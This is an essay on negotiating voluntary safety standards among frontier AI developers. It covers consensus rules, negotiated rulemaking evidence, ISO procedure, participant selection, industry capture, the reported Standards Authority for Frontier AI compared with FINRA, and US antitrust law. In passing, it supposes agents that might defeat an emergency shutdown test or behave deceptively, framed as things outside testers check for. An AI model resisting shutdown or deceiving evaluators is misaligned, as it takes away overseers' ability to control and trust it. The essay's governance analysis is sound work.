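Reaching an agreement takes seven steps. The parties test whether agreement is possible, write ground rules, define consensus, negotiate on one draft, take it back to their organisations, sign it, and set a date for revising it.

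### What each party would do without a deal

A party has no reason to sign a text that leaves it worse off than its BATNA, the best it can do if the talks fail. Suppose the developers are negotiating with a government over how many weeks to allow for the outside test. Both sides think that if the talks fail, a law requiring six weeks and no requirement are equally likely, so the expected delay is three weeks. If each side would concede one week to avoid fighting over the law, the developers will accept up to four weeks and the government will accept as few as two. They can agree on any figure in that range.

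If an election then cuts the chance of a law to one in six, the expected delay falls to one week. The developers will now accept two weeks at most. They may be as worried about agents as before, but they would reject three weeks because they would do better without an agreement.

Talks can also fail because the parties judge their alternatives differently. If the developers put the chance of a law at one in six and the government puts it at five in six, the developers will accept at most two weeks and the government will demand at least four. *Best Practices for Deliberating and Deciding* (Public Policy Research Institute and Consensus Building Institute, 2003) includes a worksheet that negotiators can use to consider whether the other side is realistic about its best alternative to a negotiated agreement (BATNA). In this example, a briefing from someone who knows the legislature might help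 more than another round of proposals.

Among competitors, the most attractive alternative to signing is often to stay out while everyone else signs. The developer that stays out benefits from its rivals' caution and releases its own model on time. The agreement can remove this option by taking effect only once all six developers have signed, but this also lets any one of them hold up the rest.

### Ground rules

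Ground rules are the written procedures that participants accept before they start. EPA's *Designing the Process* suggests that a facilitator bring a draft, which the whole group then discusses and adopts. This gives the parties an early, fairly easy agreement. EPA warns against simply copying another group's rules, because most groups wrote theirs for a particular process.

A forum's ground rules usually cover its purpose, the end product, the timetable, confidentiality and dealings with the press. They should also cover what members may do outside the forum. For example, a developer might lobby a legislature against a clause while still negotiating it, and the other members will want to know beforehand whether that is acceptable. Some groups admit a substitute only if that person has attended every meeting, since a newcomer may reopen settled points.

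The group also needs to decide what happens if it can't agree. It could publish the points of agreement and the objections as advice, so the work isn't lost. The members should know the fallback from the start, because a party that likes it has less reason to compromise.

A facilitator chairs the meetings, while a mediator also helps the parties negotiate, often by meeting them separately. The Public Policy Research Institute and Consensus Building Institute expect parties who use a mediator well to spend about 80 percent of their time in separate meetings and caucuses. A developer can tell a mediator the longest delay it could bear, without having to tell its competitors.

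### Deciding what counts as consensus

EPA thinks the decision rule is probably the most important ground rule. The table applies four common decision rules to a group of 15 members, who belong to several caucuses of allied interests.

| Rule | The text passes if | 14 in favour, 1 abstains | 13 in favour, 1 abstains, 1 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Every member says yes | Fails | Fails |
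| No objection | No member says no | Passes | Fails |
| Consensus of interests | Every caucus says yes, even if some of its members do not | Passes if the abstainer's caucus says yes | Passes if both members' caucuses say yes |
| Three-quarters supermajority | At least 12 members say yes | Passes | Passes |

The committee that spent hours choosing a meeting date had required unanimity on each separate recommendation. After consulting several experts, it switched to a no-objection rule for whole packages of recommendations and stopped requiring any consensus on meeting dates and the order of the agenda. EPA reports that the committee's members then reached consensus on packages of recommendations they had failed to agree on individually.

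The committee made these changes together, so we can't tell from this case which one rescued it. But a package can pass even when each item in it would be vetoed alone. Suppose that giving outside testers full access would leave the developers 2 points worse off, measured in whatever each side values, and the testers 5 points better off. Keeping the results confidential for 90 days would leave the developers 4 points better off and the testers 1 point worse off. If the group decides on each item separately, the developers veto the first and the testers veto the second. Together, the items leave the developers 2 points better off and the testers 4.

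A no-objection rule makes agreement easier, but a company's silence is weak evidence that it will do what was agreed. The six developers could use the rule while drafting and require an explicit yes at the end. In a voluntary agreement, a developer that loses a supermajority vote can refuse to sign, so supermajority voting works better for procedural questions or advice.

EPA also describes a way to weigh dissent without a vote, in which the group can ask an objector to find one other member who shares the objection. This keeps a single member from blocking the group over a minor point, but it can also silence the only member who has noticed a serious flaw. A group working on safety should at least record the objection and the reason for it.

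### Working on one draft

If every party brings its own text, the talks can turn into a contest over whose wording survives. The Public Policy Research Institute and Consensus Building Institute recommend a "single-text procedure", in which one person or a small team writes a working draft and the others improve it rather than sending comments on its shortcomings. For example, a developer that thinks "outside tester" is too vague has to propose a definition.

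Before drafting starts, the parties need to explain their interests and agree on the relevant data. If one developer says shutdown tests take two days and another says three weeks, they may be describing different tests. The parties should then spend time inventing options without committing to any. Negotiators may need their employers' permission even to do this, since a suggestion can be mistaken for an offer.

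Forum members can start from general principles and work towards details, settle one issue at a time, or combine complete proposals from each side. Taking the easy issues first gives an inexperienced group some early success, but it can use up concessions that members might have traded for agreement on harder issues. The group can avoid this by treating every offer as tentative until it has settled the whole text.

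### Taking it back, signing and revising

Negotiators should report back to their organisations throughout the talks. Otherwise, colleagues who haven't heard the months of argument, such as a company's lawyers, may find the finished text quite different from what they expected. The Public Policy Research Institute and Consensus Building Institute also want the ground rules to state how each organisation will approve the text. A chief executive may be able to commit a company, while an advocacy coalition may have to poll its members.

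An organisation sometimes asks for one more change at this point, which can send everyone back for another round of approval. If each organisation instead gives a conditional answer, such as "we will sign if the test can take place at our premises", the negotiators can make small changes without a full review. They should also watch for splinter groups that reject a text their own organisation has accepted. In an AI company, this might be a product team that intends to treat the test as optional.

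The signed text should state what each party will do, how, by when, and who is responsible. "Developers will arrange suitable testing" is too vague because it doesn't make anyone in particular responsible. A clearer version is "The head of security will commission an outside shutdown test before any agent gets live access, starting on 1 March." The form of the agreement also affects its treatment under competition law. O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, note that US law gives genuine standard-setting special protection from antitrust claims, which makes it a less risky way for AI companies to work together on safety. An agreement to delay products may not qualify for this protection.

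Finally, the parties set a date for revision and list the events that would make them meet sooner. The two institutes suggest meeting early if there is an apparent violation, if the agreement fails to produce the expected results, or if a party feels its interests are under threat. The six developers would also meet early if a model defeats the shutdown test. They should also decide whether the old text stays in force if they miss the revision date, because if it lapses, a developer that dislikes it could end it by delaying the meeting.

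### The record of negotiated rulemaking

The best-studied attempts to negotiate rules this way come from US federal agencies. In *negotiated rulemaking*, a committee of officials and affected parties tries to agree on a proposed rule, which then goes through the usual public comment. The Federal Aviation Administration was the first to try it, in 1983, for rules on airline pilots' flight and rest times.

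The Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990 requires the head of an agency to consider seven conditions before setting up a committee. The Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking* (2006) lists them:

- The rule is needed.
- It will significantly affect a limited number of identifiable interests.
- A balanced committee is reasonably likely to represent them and negotiate in good faith.
- The committee is reasonably likely to reach consensus within a fixed time.
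- Negotiating will not delay the rule.
- The agency has the resources and will commit them.
- The agency will base its proposal on the consensus as far as the law allows.

The Act normally limits the committee to 25 members, and agreement must be unanimous unless the committee chooses another rule. The agreed text is not binding, so the agency may drop it and members may oppose a rule they helped write. A voluntary forum of AI developers could meet most of these conditions, but it usually has no agency ready to turn its text into law, so its members have less reason to take the drafting seriously.

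Advocates such as Philip Harter, co-author of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) manual, expected negotiation to save time and prevent lawsuits. Coglianese (1997), in *Assessing Consensus*, tested both claims on the federal government's first 13 years of negotiated rules. He found that at the EPA, which used the method most, negotiated and ordinary rules both took roughly three years on average. Litigants challenged six of the agency's 12 negotiated rules in court, a higher rate than for its rules overall.

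Harter replied in *Assessing the Assessors* (2000) that Coglianese should not have included cases in which the agency had not followed through on a committee's consensus, or treated every court petition alike, whether or not it attacked what the committee had agreed. The sample had only 12 rules, so if two of the six challenged rules did not belong in it, the rate of challenges would fall from 50 to 40 percent. Even if all 12 belong, the sample is so small that the underlying rate could plausibly be anything from about a quarter to three-quarters.

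In *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking*, Coglianese (2001) stood by his findings and added that Harter had no credible evidence that negotiated rules were better. The Congressional Research Service cites other studies with conflicting results. A 1992 study of four negotiations found that the method saved time, while a 1999 study found no discernible effect on the time between proposed and final rules.

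Coglianese is more convincing than Harter about speed and lawsuits. Under the Act, agencies are meant to choose rules for negotiation on which consensus is likely, so negotiated rules should have had an advantage, but one is hard to see in the results. But his finding doesn't show that negotiation causes lawsuits, and Harter is right that a lawsuit is a crude measure of failure. Coglianese himself wrote that a court petition doesn't by itself mean the process failed. He left out other possible benefits, such as better compliance, because he was testing the claims advocates made most often.

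Participants tended to value the process. In one study that the Congressional Research Service describes, they were happier with the quality of the information than people who had only sent comments on ordinary rules. They also bore substantial costs from attending so many meetings. Freeman and Langbein, in *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit*, considered most claims on both sides largely untested. This research gives little help in judging whether companies will do what they agreed to do, which is the important question for frontier AI. A convener shouldn't promise that negotiation will be quicker.

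### How an ISO standard passes

ISO also seeks consensus, but countries vote on the text. A standard normally goes through six stages.

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Proposal | Member countries vote on whether to start, and enough of them must offer experts |
| Preparation | A working group of experts writes a draft |
| Committee | National members comment, and the committee looks for consensus; it may skip this stage |
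| Enquiry | ISO's members comment and vote over 12 weeks |
| Approval | Members vote on the final text over eight weeks; ISO skips this if the enquiry led to no technical changes |
| Publication | ISO issues the standard |

At the enquiry and approval stages, two-thirds of the committee's participating countries must vote in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against. For example, if 45 countries vote and all are participating members, 30 must approve. But 12 votes against will defeat the draft even if the other 33 countries support it.

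ISO and the IEC define consensus as general agreement, without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important interest, after a real attempt to reconcile the arguments. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) points out that this doesn't require unanimity. If civil society groups make up 15 percent of a body and most of them object, the other 85 percent could still claim consensus after hearing them out. A rule requiring consensus within each class of participant would prevent this.

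For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards to find out how well this process suits advanced AI, using fairness in large language models as a case study. ISO standards take 18, 24 or 36 months to develop. Faster routes, including one that lets an outside organisation submit a specification it has already written, are still slow compared with AI development and allow less scrutiny of corporate influence.

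Opening the process to more people can slow it further. Some interviewees said new members, who could not attend consistently, reopened questions the group had nearly settled. One thought it takes more than 18 months to become comfortable with the procedures. Large technology companies can pay people to do this work full-time and place experts on several national committees, which gives them influence in a system where each country has one vote. Yet OpenAI and several other advanced AI companies were largely absent.

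Disputes over values are also difficult for bodies that expect members to argue on technical grounds. One interviewee cited an American test for discrimination, which compares selection rates between groups. A system built to follow it would be illegal to deploy in the UK. Disputes over where to set an AI danger threshold are also partly about values.

Roberts and Ziosi conclude that ISO and similar bodies should standardise established, "trailing-edge" practice, especially management processes. They would leave detailed methods at the frontier to faster organisations, such as industry consortia and government AI institutes. An ISO standard could then require a shutdown test by an outside party, while a government institute published and updated the test method.

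This is sensible advice, but one case study isn't enough to confirm it, and Roberts and Ziosi did not choose theirs to be representative. A reader who had worked on AI standards made a related point in response to O'Keefe and colleagues. He thought standards were useful for spreading the leaders' practices to everyone else, but could not easily influence the leaders themselves. If he is right, a formal standard on agent testing might mostly help the many smaller organisations that test agents, and have little effect on the companies whose agents are most dangerous.

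### The case for private standards

Mueller and Yoo are more hopeful, and want voluntary standards, written by bodies open to many kinds of participant, to be a main way of governing AI. They argue that such standards compare well with government regulation as it exists, though they don't claim the standards are ideal. Private bodies can draw on people who work with the technology, respond faster to changes in it and operate across borders. Several bodies can also try different approaches at once, so that users can adopt the one that works best.

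One of Mueller and Yoo's examples is California's SB 1047, which would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Within months of the governor's veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that reportedly matched leading Western ones with much less computation. A private body could have changed such a threshold without a formal public process. But Mueller and Yoo concede that standards bodies often have the same delays as governments, because the procedures that slow them down also make their decisions legitimate.

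Mueller and Yoo also agree with Roberts and Ziosi more than their title suggests. Both papers warn against standardising too early. Mueller and Yoo cite the competition over internet standards in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when ISO designed an elaborate architecture in advance, with the backing of many governments. ISO lost to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which wanted to see working implementations before approving anything. They also criticise ISO for making outsiders take part through national bodies and for charging about $250 for its main AI management standard.

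The main disagreement is over how much voluntary adoption can achieve. The internet favoured voluntary adoption because a company that ignored the common protocols could not connect to anyone. Roberts and Ziosi point out that most AI safety standards deal with harm to other people, so companies gain less by adopting them. For example, a model works well without an outside test of whether it can be shut down. Mueller and Yoo accept that AI depends less on common standards than the internet does, and they want governments to keep the threat of regulation in reserve. That threat would make refusing a standard less attractive, but their argument then depends on governments being able to regulate.

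The six developers could use the IETF's method whichever side is right. Two of them could run the shutdown test on real agents before all six adopt it, so that the other four would be voting on a procedure that had worked at least twice.

### Agreeing on where the danger begins

A shutdown test is easier to agree on than a limit on capability, because nobody knows exactly where a capability becomes dangerous. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied a similar problem in climate policy in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). They put students in groups of ten and gave each player ten chips worth 10 cents each and ten worth €1 each, which the player could keep or put into a common pool. Every chip in the pool paid each player 5 cents, but if the pool fell short of a threshold, every player lost €15. The players first proposed a target and made non-binding pledges of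 what they would give.

Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips, while others knew only that it lay between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely. Most groups that knew the threshold reached it. The others gave far less, fell short of their own pledges and almost always suffered the loss. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference.

The result follows from the payoffs. When the threshold is exactly 150 and the pool stands at 149, a player who adds one more chip saves €15. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more chip within that range reduces the chance of the loss by only one percentage point. The player who gives it gets back 20 cents, made up of 15 cents from the lower risk and 5 cents paid by the pool. No player gains by giving up €1 for 20 cents, although the ten players together would get back €2.

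In *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range of possible thresholds. They found that cooperation was much more successful when the uncertainty was small, and that the dividing line was fairly sharp. With the payoffs above, a €1 chip pays for itself only if the range is narrower than about 16 chips. Halving the range from 100 chips to 50 would raise the return on that chip from 20 cents to 35, still less than its €1 cost. By analogy, research that somewhat reduces uncertainty about an AI danger threshold may not make an agreement any easier to keep.

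Developers face at least as much uncertainty as the students did. They don't know which test score marks the point where a model could do great harm, or whether such a point exists. A developer that thinks its next step will probably be safe has a reason to take it, even if all developers would prefer to stop together.

But the game differs from AI development. The students' chips were added together, so one player could make up for another who gave too little. If one of six developers can build a catastrophic model, restraint by the other five won't compensate. That developer may also have more reason to be careful, because its own decision could cause the disaster. And the students played for small sums in a short experiment, while companies deal with one another for years and can inspect one another's work. The experiments are good evidence that uncertainty about a threshold weakens cooperation,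 but we can't use them to predict whether a particular AI agreement will hold.

Developers could replace the unknown danger point with a known limit. For example, they could agree to slow down when a model completes a particular hacking test without help. However, the students who knew their threshold cooperated because falling short of it would certainly cost them money. A developer that crosses an agreed limit may suffer no harm, especially if the limit is cautious. The agreement therefore needs another way to deter developers from crossing it, such as outside inspection and a penalty that the signatories accept in advance.

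## Choosing who takes part

Outside inspection requires an inspector the signatories trust. Six developers might choose a different firm if Hugging Face took part in the decision. The choice of participants affects what a standard requires as well as who accepts it, so a convener should be able to give a reason for including each one.

### Drawing up the list

A convener can find candidates by asking five questions about the proposed standard. The table shows the answers for the outside test of an agent's emergency shutdown.

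| Question | Candidates | Usual role |
|---|---|---|
| Who must change their conduct? | Developers, and smaller companies that test agents | A vote |
| Who bears the risk? | Organisations whose servers an agent might reach, such as Hugging Face or a health department | A vote, through representatives |
| Who has the knowledge? | Engineers who build the shutdown, outside evaluators, security researchers | Evidence and drafting |
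| Who can block the result? | A leading developer that stays out, a cloud company, a trade association | Depends on how they can block it |
| Who gives the result authority? | Regulators, government AI institutes, insurers, large customers | Observation, with a promise to respond |

One organisation can appear in several rows. An outside evaluator, for example, knows how to run tests but also sells them, so it gains from a rule that requires them. The convener should write down every reason a candidate is on the list, because listing only expertise can hide a commercial interest.

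Candidates who can block the result need the most thought. If a cloud company has to supply isolated servers for the test, the standard fails without its help, so it should probably have a vote. But if a trade association gets a vote because it threatened to lobby against the standard, other groups will learn to make threats. The convener can instead interview the association, consult it on drafts and answer its objections in writing.

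The next step is to group the names by their interests. Six developers that sell access to closed models want much the same thing from a testing rule. A developer that releases open models, which anyone can download and run, has a different problem because it cannot recall a model after a failed test. Giving that developer a seat adds more to the forum than adding a seventh closed-model developer.

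A representative also needs a constituency. To check for one, the convener can ask who would complain if this person made a bad concession. If nobody would, she speaks only for herself, which is fine for an expert but not for a member meant to represent the public. Before invitations go out, the assessor should ask each interviewee who is missing from the list.

### Votes, consultation and observation

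Voting members can accept or reject the text. Consulted parties comment on drafts and should get a written answer, but cannot block the text. Observers read the papers, attend meetings, and speak when the chair asks them to. Each invitation should state the role offered. Many people at the EU Code's first plenary may have thought they would help draft the text, when their role was closer to consultation.

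Regulators are often better as observers than as voting members, because a regulator that votes for a lenient standard will find it awkward to enforce a stricter one later. But if regulators stay silent, the group could spend months on a test that no authority will rely on. The convener can ask them to warn the group early about drafts they could not use.

Not every voting member needs access to secrets. For example, a member can vote on whether developers must fix a flaw within a week without seeing the code that exploits it. A few technically qualified members, including at least one who doesn't work for a developer, can read the details and tell the others whether the proposed rule would deal with the flaw.

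### How composition changes the text

In 1980, members of the US National Fire Protection Association voted on whether its model electrical code should permit plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires. An expert panel had approved the change, but makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and attend the meeting. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The recruits had swung the vote without adding any evidence about plastic conduit. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court upheld a damages verdict against the largest producer of steel conduit.

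A small change in seats can have a large effect even without such tactics. Suppose a panel of seven decides by simple majority how many days outside testers get with a new model. Developers want 5 days, testers want 20, and representatives of organisations at risk want 30. The middle member's preference will beat any alternative. With four developers, two testers and one representative of those at risk, the panel chooses 5 days. If a second representative replaces one of the developers, it chooses 20.

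Suppose also that developers will accept at most 12 days unless a law forces them to allow more. Without such a law, no developer will follow the second panel's rule. If each group had to approve the text, the panel might settle on 10 or 12 days, which is less than the testers want but acceptable to the developers. A balanced panel is therefore most useful when an authority can enforce its text, or when the text also needs the developers' consent.

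Who takes part also influences which subjects come up. The Frontier Model Forum's members are all developers, which may be why its issue brief is weak on notifying victims. A member from Hugging Face would probably have raised the subject.

### A small table or a wide one

A few leading developers can meet within days, show one another logs they would never publish, and choose a method they know will work on their own systems. But they may write rules that suit themselves, and outsiders have little reason to trust the result. A wider group notices more problems and its standards are more widely accepted, but it takes longer and is more likely to leak confidential information.

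The EU Code suggests that many people can comment on a text without slowing it much, as long as few of them can block it. A convener can therefore have a small group draft a standard, a wide group comment on it, and a balanced group approve it. An urgent fix for a hole in a test environment can skip comment and approval, since an imperfect fix would harm hardly anyone. A standard that determines which models a company may sell should go through all three steps.

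### Industry capture

*Industry capture* happens when a body meant to constrain an industry comes to serve it. The familiar result is a lenient rule, but a strict rule can also be a sign of capture if the leading companies can afford to comply and their smaller competitors cannot.

Both fears came up in the autumn of 2026. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He accepted that AI needs guardrails, but objected to who was writing them. David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, called a plan for legislation by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "regulatory capture", arguing that large companies can absorb fixed costs that start-ups cannot,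 as reported in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article.

The arithmetic partly supports Sacks. A $5 million audit takes 0.025 percent of annual revenue at a company that earns $20 billion, but 10 percent at one that earns $50 million. However, a small company's model can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download it and remove its safeguards. Basing exemptions on a model's capability rather than its developer's revenue would answer much of his objection without exempting dangerous models from small companies.

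Gomez competes with the companies he criticises, and Sacks was defending an administration that had resisted new rules, so neither is neutral. Karpf (2026) does not sell a competing model. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks of AI worse, but points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. Even a sincere executive in that position has strong reasons to prefer rules that leave the company ahead.

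The usual argument for including developers is that only they have the necessary knowledge. They have the logs, the unreleased models and most of the engineers who understand them. Some in the industry doubt that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, has the expertise and money to examine increasingly complex models, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). A panel without developers could easily require a test that doesn't work.

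That is a good argument for including developers, but a weak one for giving them control. A developer can provide logs and explain them without voting on the resulting standards. Part of its advantage also comes from secrecy, and outsiders can learn what it knows if it gives them access. Anthropic has promised outside evaluators permanent access like that of its own employees, and OpenAI has said it will do the same. Evaluators who have worked inside several companies may know more than any single developer about how the companies' safeguards compare.

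Balanced voting is the most direct way to keep developers from dominating a forum. The American National Standards Institute, which accredits US standards bodies, has a benchmark that no single type of interest should hold more than a third of the votes on a safety standard. In a group of 15, that allows five developers. The other ten members can pass a text over the developers' objections if it needs two-thirds of the votes, but not if it needs three-quarters, so the convener has to choose the seats and the voting rule together. The convener should also count an investor in a developer, or an academic whose laboratory a developer funds, as part of the industry.

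Civil society representatives need funding as well as votes, since few charities can match the full-time staff that large companies send. Five full-time experts at $250,000 each would cost $1.25 million a year, far less than the cost of training a frontier model. Developers can provide the money through a fixed levy, but someone else should award it for a set term, so that no representative loses their salary for voting against a developer.

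An independent chair also helps, but the complaints about the EU Code suggest that this independence needs to be backed by rules on private meetings.

### From Hassabis's proposal to the Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been considering a standards body of their own, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The idea goes back to a manifesto that Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, published on 14 July 2026. He wanted a US-led body that would examine frontier models before release and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown (Constantin, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, 2026). He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokerage firms with industry funding and government oversight.

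Hassabis proposed a body whose board would consist mostly of independent technical experts, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. The body would test models for dangerous skills in hacking and biology and for deceptive behaviour. At first, developers would submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Start-ups and academic systems would be exempt.

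These seats go to people with knowledge, people with authority and the companies that must change. They don't obviously include anyone who bears the risk, unless the government representatives fill that role. The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI supported the proposal within about a day. Amodei agreed with the general direction, but in June he had argued for a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, with legal power to block unsafe models.

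The White House had drafted an executive order on a public-private body, but the work stopped after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed new rules, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. Officials told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) attributes the failure to a lack of support inside the administration, though the two accounts could both be true.

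OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Google and Anthropic on a standards body. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027.

The Authority would reportedly support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting incidents, and specify how developers should keep their earlier voluntary promises. It would also decide who is qualified to audit developers. The working group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself, or how it would divide the work with CAISI.

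The people under discussion for the top positions included Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House, Arati Prabhakar, who advised the Biden White House, and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. ETV Bharat reports that the companies had approached Krishnan and Prabhakar about becoming chief executive. The possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, founder of the evaluation group METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

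Barnes and Christiano know the subject well, but both have a stake in the standards, and experts without one are hard to find. Barnes's organisation, METR, evaluates frontier models, so she might help decide what qualifications such evaluators need. Christiano would advise on standards for a company whose foundation he helps govern. An appointments committee could handle such conflicts by publishing them and excluding the person from particular decisions, but the developers should not be the only ones who appoint that committee.

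Meta is the most notable absentee. Zuckerberg rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and argued that each company should make its own products safe. The organisers expected to leave Meta and many open-model developers out of the first evaluations, though a sufficiently capable model could bring them in later. This would let the three founders start quickly and define "frontier" before the companies it might later cover had a vote.

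Meta has accepted other commitments, including the White House's voluntary accord, which it signed on 29 September, as did Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* notes that the accord lets each company choose its own auditor. Meta therefore seems willing to let an auditor check its controls, but not to let its competitors decide how. A balanced board might reduce that resistance more than a safety argument would.

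The accord also affects the Authority's timetable. The accord's signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. If the Authority launches in 2027 and then starts work on auditors' qualifications, the companies will already have hired their auditors.

Stan mentions Bill Gates and the former Meta executive Nick Clegg among the critics who doubted that the industry should police itself at all. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating an institution, which may not solve the problem. This is a fair concern about a new institution, since the Forum already has a mandate to identify best practices. The best response would be to give the new institution a power that the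 Forum lacks, such as refusing to certify an unqualified auditor.

The Authority still seems to have been only a plan in early December 2026. Some little-known websites reported a formal launch in October, but no company announcement or major news report appears to confirm it. The early December Axios article reviewing the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay on slowing development mentions the White House accord but no new standards body. The omission is weak evidence that the Authority had not launched, though a launch by three leading developers would have been an odd thing to leave out. The details of the plan are also uncertain, because although OpenAI confirmed the talks, the reported functions and candidates come mainly from unnamed people who spoke to The Information in September.

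### What FINRA has that the plan lacks

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal (July) | Reported plan (September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government supervisor | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | US government | None |
| Who must take part | Nearly every brokerage firm that deals with the public | Nobody at first; later, any developer that deploys a frontier model in the US | Not settled |
| Board | More public members than industry members | Independent majority | Not reported |
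| Penalty for a bad failure | Fines, suspension or expulsion from the business | Eventually, no US deployment | Not set out |

FINRA is also private and funded by the industry, so those two features don't disqualify the Authority. The difference is that the SEC oversees FINRA. It approves most changes to FINRA's rules, usually after public comment, and hears appeals from firms that FINRA has punished. It can also inspect FINRA, change its rules and remove its officers. A developer outside the founding three would particularly want a right of appeal. Without one, a developer whose model wrongly failed the Authority's test could complain only to a body that its competitors had set up.

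Karpf makes a related point in his newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). Amodei had compared outside monitoring of Anthropic to bank supervision, and Karpf replies that bank regulators have an effect only because they are backed by serious government penalties. That may be too strong, since bad publicity can also hurt a company. Still, a brokerage firm that defies FINRA can lose the right to trade, and nobody has explained what penalty a developer would face for defying the Authority.

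Having a supervisor doesn't guarantee good supervision. Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm belonged to FINRA, and both FINRA and the SEC missed his fraud. Still, outsiders can complain to the SEC, and Congress can question its officials when something goes wrong.

The Authority might still get a supervisor. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democratic Representative Lori Trahan was reworking a frontier AI bill to add audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Amodei wrote on 30 November that only a legal mandate could make every company comply. If the founders expect a law, they could give the Authority a balanced board and an appeals process now, which would make it easier for Congress to build on.

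### Competition law

The Sherman Act, the main US law on agreements between competitors, prohibits agreements that restrain trade unreasonably. Courts condemn a few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, without asking whether they did any good. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition.

An agreement on how to test models will usually fall under the rule of reason, because a common test helps customers compare products and each company still decides what to build. A 2004 law gives standards bodies further protection, including from the tripled damages that antitrust plaintiffs can normally win. The law protects the organisation but not the companies that take part. To qualify, a body must have open procedures, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus. A convener that includes only three developers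 may therefore lose legal protection as well as legitimacy.

Testing becomes riskier when competitors use it to exclude a rival. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a heater manufacturer claimed that a gas association had denied its heaters a seal of approval after tests influenced by competitors, and that utilities then refused to supply gas for them. The Supreme Court let the case go ahead. A similar claim could arise if the Authority failed an outsider's model and cloud companies then agreed not to host it.

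An agreement to slow down carries much more legal risk, because it looks like competitors limiting output. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. Developers who defended a joint pause by saying that racing is unsafe would be making much the same argument.

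In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI developers promise not to cross common limits until researchers could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree On Development* reported that the limits would be based partly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Lower scores are better, and a score of 8 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it had to choose among eight equally likely options. A plaintiff could call this agreement a cap on product quality. No court seems to have ruled on such an agreement between AI companies, so the outcome is uncertain.

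Developers have legally safer ways to slow down. Each can set its own limit independently and publish it. They can also lobby together for a law that limits everyone, because US law generally protects joint requests to the government. The Justice Department can state in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan, though that wouldn't stop a private lawsuit.

Congress could also grant an antitrust exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for one a ruse. Their suspicion is reasonable, because companies allowed to discuss when to slow down could easily move on to launch dates and prices. A narrow exemption could cover only named safety limits, expire after two years and require a government official to attend the talks.

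A supervisor like FINRA's would help here too. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court allowed stock exchanges to fix commission rates because the SEC could supervise them. Twelve years earlier, it had refused to protect the same exchange when the SEC could not review the exchange's action. By giving up on government oversight, the three developers may have lost their best legal defence for the slowdown Hassabis wanted his proposed body to coordinate.

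### Which countries take part

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* considers three possible groups for international work: the ten countries and the EU that signed the Seoul Declaration on AI in May 2024; the United States and China, possibly with other Seoul signatories; and a group open to the whole world. The paper treats these as tracks that can run in parallel.

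The Seoul group seems best suited to detailed test methods. Its members include several allies with technical institutes, which can share sensitive results and repeat one another's work. This cooperation has continued through changes of name and policy. AISI replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in 2025, and the American institute became CAISI the same year. In October 2026, AISI still listed an American centre, apparently CAISI under its newest name, among the partners it had worked with on testing.

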